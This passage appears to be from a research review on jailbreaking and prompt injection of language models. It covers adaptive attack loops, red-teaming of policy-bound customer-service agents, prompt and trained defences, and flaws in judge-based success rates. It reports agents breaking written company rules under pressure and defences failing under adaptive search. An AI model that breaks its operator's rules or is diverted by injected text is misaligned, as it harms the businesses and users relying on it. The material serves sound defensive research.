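The closest recent counterpart for refusals of harmful requests is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). The study ran TAP, PAP and PAIR on Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. The generators were open Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters, modified to remove their refusals, and were presumably much weaker than their targets.

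TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. These low rates are consistent with a large capability gap, but the 8.5% against Opus 4.8 still amounts to 667 harmful answers. Most successes came within the first one or two refinements, so extra rounds would not have helped this generator much.

PAP succeeded on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1, the newest target. However, Franco had switched to a newer generator before testing Fable 5.1, so some of the increase may be due to a better generator rather than a weaker target.

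The order of targets can also change with the task, as it did in the agent benchmark. Jain and colleagues found the same reversal when Opus 4.6 was the only generator, so differences between generators can't explain it. No single measure of a target's capability could predict it either.

### Does progress favour the generator or the target?

Hagendorff and colleagues see progress as a threat to safeguards, because new models can weaken the protections of older ones. Panfilov and colleagues emphasise that new models are also harder to attack. The two views are compatible, because attacks on an unchanged model become more successful as new generators appear, while an attacker whose abilities stay the same faces increasingly difficult targets.

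When the generator and target improve equally, the capability gap stays the same, and the outcome depends on each new target's safeguards. The Gemini results give a rough idea of that outcome, because a model attacking itself has a gap of zero. Such attacks succeeded in 83% of scenarios for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. The targets therefore improved more than the generators overall, though not at every step. These results cover one developer's models and one kind of attack, and the open models' results suggest that other developers have not made the same gains.

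A measured refusal rate therefore goes out of date even if nobody changes the model. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears, since attackers can use it as a generator.

### The forecast for weaker attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to predict how often human attackers would succeed. They assigned a human attacker a fixed exam score of 89.8% and used a line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The predicted success rate is 31% against a target with the same score, 11% against a target that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%.

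The direction of this forecast is more reliable than its numbers. In the paper's fits for individual targets, leaving out the four early Llama models, the median values of k and b are 1.45 and 1.23, and only one of the 23 targets has an intercept as low as −0.79. With those median values, the human's success rate would still fall, but much later, from 77% against an equal target to 53% against one that scores 95% and 9% against one that scores 99%.

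Later evidence offers some support. Kurakin and colleagues report that old attacks from a public competition between human testers, replayed on newer models, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The people who wrote those attacks might do better if they could adapt them. In *GPT-Red*, which used scenarios from a similar competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when given a single attempt. A model OpenAI trained specifically to attack succeeded in far more scenarios.

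A fixed exam score also describes a human attacker poorly. People learn from one target to the next, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, and they can use a stronger model as their generator. The forecast applies best to people working by hand with today's methods.

Weak models can improve through training too. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Qwen2.5-7B achieved 37% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1 in multi-turn conversations. After reinforcement learning on the task, it achieved 84.5%, well above the 60% for a model twice its size without this training. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might miss such a jump, but they also noted that generators trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. OpenAI tried to avoid that weakness by training its attacker against a varied group of defenders that were also improving, and the attacker also worked on targets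 it had not trained against.

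## Safety rules written in the prompt, tested against adaptive attacks

Most of the refusals in the earlier sections came at least partly from training. But training doesn't teach a model one company's own rules, such as an airline's ban on changes to its cheapest tickets. The company usually puts these rules in the system prompt of its customer service agent, so such agents give a fairly direct test of how well a policy written in the prompt holds.

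### Agents with a company policy

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) ran this test at IBM in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They started from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a customer and uses tools to read and change a database. They ran an agent without a policy on all 50 airline tasks, listed every action it took that was not among the correct ones, and checked by hand which of those actions violated the policy. This left 20 tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. For an online shop, they took 30 tasks and added a rule that the agent must verify a secret token before any sensitive action. The verification tool always returned a failure, so any agent that went ahead with such an action broke the rule.

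An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. An agent that became confused and did nothing counted as safe, and nobody had to interpret the wording of a reply.

A language model played two kinds of customer. The ordinary customer asked for the forbidden thing with no plan for getting past the rule. The adaptive customer had the full policy and adjusted to the agent's replies, but carried nothing over between conversations. Each request ran four times, for up to 30 turns each time.

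With GPT-4o as both customer and agent, the agent broke the airline's written rules in 42.5% of conversations with the ordinary customer, who had no strategy, and in 70% with the adaptive customer. It broke the shop's rule in 0% and 2.5% of conversations, respectively. One likely reason is that a tool's result settled whether the shop's agent could grant a request, while many of the airline's rules have exceptions that depend on the customer's circumstances. With Qwen2.5-70B as the agent, however, the adaptive customer got past the shop's rule 31.7% of the time.

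### Repeating the policy and ranking it first

Nakash and colleagues then tried three changes to the airline agent's prompt. The first put the policy between tags and told the model to give it the highest priority and the user's input the lowest. The second repeated the full policy before every reply. The third repeated only the passages relevant to the customer's request, as selected by a separate model.

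They estimated success over several tries from the four runs of each request. If c of the four runs succeeded, the chance that at least one of k tries would succeed is

1 − C(4 − c, k) / C(4, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One success in four runs gives 25% for one try, 50% for two and 100% for four. This table averages the results over five agents, with GPT-4o as the customer.

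| Change to the prompt | Ordinary customer, one try | Ordinary customer, four tries | Adaptive customer, one try | Adaptive customer, four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 69% | 68% | 85% |
| Policy ranked above the user | 50% | 72% | 64% | 84% |
| Full policy repeated | 42% | 62% | 57% | 79% |
| Relevant part repeated | 34% | 51% | 51% | 76% |

Telling the model that the policy came first made almost no difference. Repeating the relevant part lowered success by about 16 points on a single try, for both kinds of customer. Over four tries it kept its advantage against the ordinary customer, but against the adaptive one the advantage shrank to 9 points. (The paper's text puts the last figure in the table above 80%, but its results for the five agents average 76%.)

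The effect also varied widely between agents, which the averages don't show. With the relevant part repeated, the adaptive customer's success on one try fell from 70% to 36% against GPT-4o, but only from 80% to 71% against Qwen. Against DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 49% to 56%, which could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 80 conversations about the same 20 requests. A company would have to test a reminder on its own agent before relying on it.

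Nakash and colleagues suggest that the short reminder worked better than the full one because it didn't bury the important passage in other text. Another possibility is that the second model had already found the rule that applied, so the agent didn't have to.

### A separate verifier

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, gave all the checking to a second model, the verifier. When the agent tries to change the database, for example by cancelling a booking, software holds the action back while the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that kind of action. The verifier then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Its instructions are to rely only on values that tools have confirmed, not on the user's claims.

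The main test used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. The agent should refuse in 24 of them and make a change after following the proper steps in the other 26. An agent passed a task only if it got all four runs right. Without a verifier, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed 18 of the 24 refusal tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 23. With a verifier, all three passed all 24, and none passed fewer of the tasks that required a change than it had without one.

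The verifier was always the same model as the agent, so the improvement did not come from a more capable second model. When GPT 5.4 instead reviewed its own actions as the agent, using the same policy and checklist, it passed 20 of the refusal tasks, four fewer than with the verifier. The difference is small, and Kang and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model, but it suggests that a separate verifier with a single task has some advantage.

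The verifier also needs to see the conversation. Simple checks of an action's details can confirm that a booking has no more than five passengers, but not that the customer agreed to it. By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the dialogue or on earlier lookups. When they hid the dialogue from a version of the verifier, the agent failed every run of the tasks that required a change.

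PolicyGuard still relies on rules in a prompt, because the instruction to distrust users' claims is text that a model reads. But that model now makes only one decision, which software carries out. The instruction does not always work. The verifier twice allowed forbidden actions after accepting the agent's unsupported statements, one that a gift card would cover a fare and one that a flight existed. The database rejected both actions. The verifier also blocked some legitimate actions, including a change that the customer had clearly confirmed, because the confirmation was longer than a plain "yes".

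Results outside the airline were much weaker. With GPT 5.4, the verifier left the score on the shop's refusal tasks at 6 of 7 and raised the score on a telecom company's from 8 to 9 of 88. The perfect airline scores therefore do not show how well a verifier works in general.

Kang and colleagues also tried three fixed attacks on the 24 airline refusal tasks. GPT 5.4 passed 16 to 18 of the tasks without the verifier and 21 to 23 with it. Two of the attacks came through the customer's messages, and the researchers credit the rule about tool results with stopping them. The third came through the tool results, which the verifier must trust under that rule. The verifier still helped, but its instructions gave it no clear way to tell genuine records from planted text.

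None of these attacks adapted to the verifier. An adaptive customer might do better, especially if the agent passed on the verifier's explanations of what was missing, since those would be very precise feedback. The extra protection took fairly little time and money. With GPT 5.4, it added 13 seconds to an average task and raised the cost of 200 runs from $10.83 to $13.08.

### Twelve defences, retested

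In the largest retest so far, Nasr and colleagues examined the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks by attacking 12 published defences with methods that could adjust to each one. The originally reported success rates for attackers were near zero against most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues released the results in October 2025 and presented them at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in 2026.

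One of their methods, called search, is a generator-discriminator loop that could send up to 800 queries per scenario. A second method also updated the generator's weights by reinforcement learning. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences depend on the wording of the prompt. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to stop prompt injection. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. The third, RPO, optimises a piece of text to make the model refuse harmful requests. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time.

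For the other two, Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on office tasks in which they read material an attacker may have altered. They report success rates as low as 1% for AgentDojo's own fixed attack and above 95% for the adaptive search. Results for individual models vary more. The fourth model in this table, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection.

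| Target | No defence: fixed / adaptive | Spotlighting: fixed / adaptive | Prompt Sandwiching: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |

The 1% was measured on MetaSecAlign, which the fixed attack beat only 5% of the time with no added defence, so most of that low rate came from training. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success by 2 percentage points, which is one or two scenarios out of 80. A developer who tested only the combination of Spotlighting and MetaSecAlign against the fixed attack would have seen an excellent result and could easily have credited it to Spotlighting.

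GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the 95% figure. The search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios without a defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. This gap suggests that Spotlighting made the search harder here, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt defences offered no improvement over an undefended model. They ran only one search per scenario, though, and found that results varied a lot between searches. They expect a larger budget would also give high success rates against GPT-5 Mini.

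The search was often quick in the scenarios where it succeeded. Counting only those scenarios, the median number of queries before the first success against Gemini was 13 with no defence and 14 with either prompt defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defence, about 74 with Spotlighting and 38 with Prompt Sandwiching.

People also got past the prompt defences, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. In the one scenario that tested Spotlighting, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it for four of six models. This is no evidence that Spotlighting helped, but it is weak evidence that it did harm, because the participants did not know which defence they faced and their skill and effort varied.

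### Trained defences and filters in the same retest

Defences that did not depend on prompt wording also failed. Three of them train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 96% of tests against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect a model against new ones. Training gave real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it improved.

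Four of the defences are filters, a type of guardrail. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the filter, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. The search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that an outside attacker would often lack. PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success on Gemini from 30% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%.

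The last two defences use a test hidden from the attacker to detect when the model has been diverted from its task. Against Data Sentinel, the adaptive attack made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 when the generator had no description of the defence, and 95% of the time when it had one.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank the defences. They followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks, models and definitions of success differ. They also deliberately gave the attacker a large budget, to test whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and did not try to measure the least effort a successful attack would take. A rate of 98% for one defence and 71% for another therefore does not show that the second is safer, and neither rate predicts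 how often a typical user would succeed.

### Why a written rule gives way

Databases once had a similar problem: text typed by a user could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that current models do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

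Developers label the parts of a prompt, for example as system, user or tool text. But the labels are themselves part of the input, and the model has to learn how to use them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models for signs of which source they attribute a passage to. The attribution followed the passage's style more than its label. Before the model began its answer, the degree of confusion already predicted whether an attack would work.

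Models can fail to rank the system prompt above the user's message even without an attack. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of simple conflicting instructions, such as to answer only in English and to answer only in French. When one was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, the models did not reliably follow the system prompt.

This helps to explain the results for company policies. An instruction to rank the policy first is one more piece of text in the prompt, which the model has to weigh against everything else. It can make a violation less likely but not impossible. An adaptive attack then has many chances to find a case where the rule fails. Suppose a rule cuts the chance that any one attempt succeeds from 10% to 2%. An attacker who makes 200 independent attempts will still succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

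A rule enforced in software does not have this weakness in the same form. If the shop's database blocked changes to an order until the token check had passed, no conversation with the agent could remove that block. Many policies can't be written as such a simple check, which is why Kang and colleagues used a model to check them.

### The case for keeping such rules

Defenders of prompt rules usually argue that most people who ask for something forbidden do not run a search with 800 queries. A prompt rule takes almost no effort to write, needs no access to the model's weights, and can stop a good deal of casual misuse.

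The policy-agent results support this. Suppose 10,000 customers ask an airline's agent for something its policy forbids, and 100 of them are adaptive attackers who try four times each. At the average rates for the five agents in this study, repeating the relevant part of the policy would prevent about 1,600 violations by the 9,900 ordinary customers, who try once. More than 3,000 violations by ordinary customers would remain, though newer models would probably do better. The reminder would stop only about nine of the 100 attackers, so it would be worth using but would not be an adequate defense against them.

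The claim that prompt rules barely affect performance on ordinary tasks mostly holds too. In the retest of 12 defences, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini completed about as many ordinary tasks with the two prompt defences as without them. But Spotlighting reduced the share of tasks Llama 3.3 completed from 57% to 39%, so even a few added sentences can make some models complete fewer tasks.

The strength of this reply depends on how much harm a single failure can do. An airline can tolerate some improper ticket changes. But if one success is enough to expose private records or release dangerous instructions, stopping many casual attempts is little evidence that the system is safe. An attack found by search can also spread to people who could not have found it themselves.

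### Training models to rank instructions

If models weigh a rule against other text, AI companies can try to train them to give the rule more weight. OpenAI's order of priority puts its own system instructions first, then those of the developer who builds the product, then the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a developer tells the model to tutor students in maths without giving away answers, and a student asks for just the answer; the model should offer a first step instead.

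Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the order exactly. Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and C the set that the next instruction allows. The model should then replace B by

B ∩ C, if the two sets have any response in common, and leave B unchanged otherwise.

When a student asks for a hint in French, the model gives one, because that satisfies both the student and the developer. It ignores a request for the answer, because the developer has told it to withhold the answer and it can't follow both instructions.

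To teach this, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks with rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain number. A generator without safeguards then ran a loop against the current version of GPT-5 Mini, with a limited number of tries. Reinforcement learning rewarded the target for keeping the higher-ranked rule. Because the attacks changed as the model improved, this is closer to the kind of training that had worked for image recognition than the three trained defences in the retest were. (Milad Nasr worked on both papers.)

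The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success, and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer lowered the success rate to 7.1%.

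Training also made written safety rules more effective. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original, and was about as helpful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one made the original model somewhat more robust, but on the trained model such reminders added little robustness, sometimes reduced it, and harmed other abilities more. This fits the view that reminders partly make up for an instruction ranking that the model has not learned.

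Guo and colleagues did not eliminate the problem. The success rate of an attacker they trained by reinforcement learning against the finished model started low and climbed steadily, though more slowly when the second copy checked the answers. The human results come from simple rules and about 50 attempts per task, so they can't be compared with the rates that Nasr and colleagues obtained with up to 800 queries. The trained model also did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

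Such training can teach a model to refuse too often, just as training to refuse can. If every example contains a conflict, the model can earn a high reward by refusing whenever a lower-ranked message appears. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left those tasks out, the average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83. *HIPO* (2026) addresses the same risk by making half of its training pairs conflict and half agree. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives tool output no authority to instruct the model. It also adds harmless tool output to most of the examples whose conflict lies elsewhere, so that the model doesn't learn to treat all tool output as hostile.

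Four ranks may also be too few, because an agent can take instructions from a company's settings, a project file, several users and other agents, all with different authority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled instructions with up to 12 levels of priority and told the models which labels took priority. The tests involved no attacks, and the conflicts were simple, such as whether to indent code by two spaces or four, but leading models passed only about 40% of the 853 tasks.

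That figure understates how well the models rank instructions, because a task counted as passed only if the model followed every winning instruction. The coding tasks had six winning instructions on average, and a model that handled each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, would pass about 40% of them. But the same calculation applies to an agent that has to follow many rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that skill at ranking two levels did not carry over directly to ranking many, and that changing only the format of the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

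## How judges distort attack success rates

In some of the tests described so far, a program could check whether the attack had worked, for example by looking for a changed booking or a printed password. In most studies of harmful requests, a person or, far more often, a model instead reads the target's answer and labels it a success or failure, so the judge's mistakes affect the published success rate.

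Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate be a sound estimate of its quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition even if both figures were exact, and adding patients would not make the comparison fair.

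### One name for several quantities

Research on attacks often compares success rates that come from different numbers of tries. One study reported a success rate of 89% for varying the target's text-generation settings and 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method collected 392 answers per request and kept the highest-scoring one, while GCG got a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time.

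They repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 answers to each request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The success rate for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The settings changed how the chances of success were spread across requests much more than they changed the average.

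The baseline can have the same problem. A large comparison of 17 attacks allowed each attack about 50 tries per request but sent the unaltered requests only once, which gave a baseline of 31% for Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded. The best of the 17 attacks scored 88%, and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

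A different number of tries can reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared a rewriting loop with a fixed fictional template on Vicuna. The loop scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds, and the template scored 32% with one answer per request. When both had at most five answers, the loop scored 16% and the template 66%. The loop also went from five starting points to one, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal. The 97.14% headline figure discussed earlier is also called an attack success rate, but it counted a request as a success if any of 36 conversations worked.

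The choice of requests can also distort success rates. The comparison of 17 attacks used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated them as evidence that the models broke an explicit prohibition.

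### How a judge's errors enter the rate

Even if two studies use the same requests and the same number of tries, the judge can make their results misleading. Let a be the true success rate, t the judge's true-positive rate (the share of real successes that it accepts) and f its false-positive rate (the share of failures that it accepts). On average,

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, A and B, that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For A, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 38% + 8% = 46%. For B, it counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. B looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is in which mistakes the judge makes.

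Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, a set of rules and GPT-4, often misclassified a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. The same study reported that, under the rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both later models. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, the figures were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model seemed safer.

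False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are real successes, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 2% of the failures. The judge is right about 98% of the time, but the measured success rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the accepted answers are failures.

Comparing each system with its own baseline removes part of the error. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with and without attacks, and the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. If a judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured increase equals the true increase multiplied by (t − f). False positives then can't create an increase, but they do shrink a real one. With system B's judge, a true increase of 10 percentage points would appear as 6.

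However, attacks tend to change the style of answers, so the judge's error rates may change too. Maple and colleagues had to leave one attack out of their results because of a limitation in their evaluator. They also found that their model judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe.

### Why loops collect false successes

A loop usually stops at the first answer that its discriminator accepts. If every real attempt fails, and the discriminator wrongly accepts each failure with probability f, the formula for repeated tries gives the chance of at least one false success in K attempts:

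1 − (1 − f)^K.

With a false-positive rate f of 2% and K = 25 attempts per goal, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. The loop would therefore report success on about two in five goals even if the target never gave a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a similar probability, 39.5%, for a false-positive rate of 1% over 50 attempts.

False positives can also hide real successes. If the judge accepts 90% of successes and 2% of failures, and 1% of attempts work, about 69% of the loop's runs that end in an accepted answer stop at a failed attempt. Some of those runs would have found a harmful answer if they had continued. If a more careful judge later rejects the failed attempt, the study counts the goal as a failure and makes the target look safer than it is.

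The calculation assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent, but real judges' mistakes probably aren't. If a judge errs only on a few unusual requests, extra attempts at the other requests add no false successes. But if it errs on a certain style of answer, a loop can produce more false successes than the calculation predicts, because a generator that sees the scores can learn to produce more answers in that style. Plain repetition finds such answers only by chance.

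### How often judges are wrong

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several automatic judges with human labels. The best judge agreed with people on 92.3% of answers and accepted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. At that rate, 25 independent failures would produce at least one false success 78% of the time. The chance would probably be lower in a real loop, because many of its failures are plain refusals that a judge can easily recognise. On a second set of answers, which excluded refusals, most of the judges had substantially lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of the answers they accepted were real successes.

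*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked only at answers that a judge had already accepted. The researchers ran five attacks, including PAIR, on four open models. They kept the answers that StrongREJECT, a widely used judge, had scored as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 of these answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts fit its description of the scores.)

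The researchers then gave four other judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Many of the accuracy scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

The judges might do better on the full set of answers, since the selection had removed most of the easy refusals. But a final judge that checks a loop's output is also given a selected set, mainly the answers that the discriminator accepted, so its accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably predict how well it will catch the loop's mistakes.

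The ranking of the attacks changed after the researchers corrected for false positives. In one comparison, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a request went from the highest success rate to the lowest. However, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), in which two people checked 400 accepted answers, found that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than they affected a single try, because most runs contained several harmful answers.

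The two results are compatible, because the number of accepted answers matters as well as the number of attempts. If each accepted answer has a 22% chance of being a real success, a single one is weak evidence, but ten independent ones have a 92% chance of including at least one real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several accepted answers per request, which a loop that stops at the first one can't do.

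Judges can also miss most of the real successes. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models label the same 900 answers as refusing, evasive, complying or gibberish. The models labelled from 1.0% to 24.8% of the answers as complying, while the share they did not label as refusing varied proportionally much less, from 38% to 61%. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as complying, but it still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them because most were clear refusals.

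The smaller judges classified most of the complying answers as evasive. The definition of the evasive category mentioned fiction, roleplay and disclaimers, and several of the attacks asked for answers in those forms. A small judge could therefore miss successes produced by reframing, and a loop guided by it would keep searching after an attack had succeeded. People who labelled a sample from the first set estimated that 27% of answers complied, compared with 16.5% for the reference judge on the same sample. The sample was small, but it suggests that even the reference judge missed some complying answers.

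### Answers that do not refuse and do not help

The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count every other answer as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with using a model, Qwen3-30B, to score how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives the share of their 50 harmful requests that succeeded under each method.

| Attack and target | No refusal phrase | Specific and convincing |
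|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Llama 2 7B | 88% | 8% |
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 96% | 34% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 8B | 90% | 20% |
| Translation into a less common language, average of the three targets | 96% | 2.7% |
| Unaltered request, 100 answers each, Llama 2 7B | 100% | 50% |

The translation attack often produced no answer. In 31 of 50 cases with Vicuna, the model only translated the request back into English. Some of the 100 answers to unaltered requests were incoherent text that contained words from the request. One of the researchers read these answers and estimated a success rate of about 42%, but without a formal standard. PAIR's lower figures may still be too high, because Qwen3-30B also served as its discriminator.

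A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. For a request to write a threatening letter, that hardly matters, because the text itself does the harm. For instructions, it matters a great deal, and few judges have the expertise to tell. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse maths or biology questions, attacked those refusals, and marked the answers that came back. They define the loss of quality as

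(original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy,

where the accuracy after the attack includes only questions that the model answered.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. An instruction in its system prompt then made it refuse them. With PAIR, it lost up to 91% of its original accuracy, which would leave it right about 8% of the time. The instruction itself had not damaged the model's ability, because a simple counter-instruction in the system prompt restored the answers with no loss of accuracy. Part of the loss with PAIR may have come from rewrites that changed the question. The researchers told TAP's generator not to change the question, but with TAP the model still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems.

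An attack's success rate did not predict the quality of the answers it obtained. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers to over 99% of maths problems reworded to sound dangerous, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. Larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 attacks on Claude models with five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding.

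These attacks were fixed templates, many of which put the question into a cipher, so the results don't show how much a rewriting loop would degrade a current model's answers. They do weaken the argument that an attacker who gets past a refusal will receive a poor answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of leading models not rely on this degradation when they argue that a model is safe.

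A judge can also check correctness directly. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a judge that splits an answer into ordered steps and verifies each one. The judge reclassified many apparent successes as invalid. On a set designed to test for answers that only appear to comply, it lowered the false-positive rate by 14.9 percentage points.

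### Hand checks, panels and separate judges

Researchers who publish success rates can reply that these errors are manageable if people check the results, several judges vote, or the final judge is not used in the loop. All three measures help, but they correct different errors.

Reading the accepted answers removes false positives but can't reveal the successes that the judge missed, so people also need to read a sample of the rejected answers. Human readers will not always agree either; in Bin Safi's study, pairs of annotators gave the same label to 85% of answers in one set and 79% in the other. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and attack, because an overall accuracy of 80% concealed the problem in their example.

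A panel works well if its members make different mistakes. Franco's study of Anthropic models required four of five judges to agree. If each judge wrongly accepted 2% of failed attacks, independently of the others, the panel would wrongly accept fewer than one in a million. In practice, judges share many of their mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested each judge on the answers that all the other judges had misjudged. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on these answers.

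Nguyen and colleagues advise keeping the final judge out of the loop, which prevents the generator from adapting to its scores. How much this helps again depends on how often the final judge makes the same mistakes as the judge in the loop. In the example with 25 failed attempts, the loop reports a false success on 40% of goals. A final judge that accepts one in ten of these false successes lowers the figure to 4%, but one that accepts half of them lowers it only to 20%.

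*JailMeter* (2026) is a more careful judge. It extracts evidence from a response and requires the response to fully answer the original harmful question. Its verdicts matched human labels 97.27% of the time, although on a benchmark that its own developers built.

Two simple checks would expose many of the problems described here. Researchers can run the baseline described earlier, which gives the original request as many attempts as the loop. If the same judge scores both, the baseline also includes the judge's false positives on ordinary answers. Researchers can also publish how many answers received each label, as Bin Safi proposes. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 330 answers in the first set as evasive and only nine as complying, which would have been a reason to read the evasive ones.

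Some red teaming doesn't need a success rate. If a developer only wants to know whether a model can fail in a certain way, one harmful answer that a competent person has confirmed is enough.

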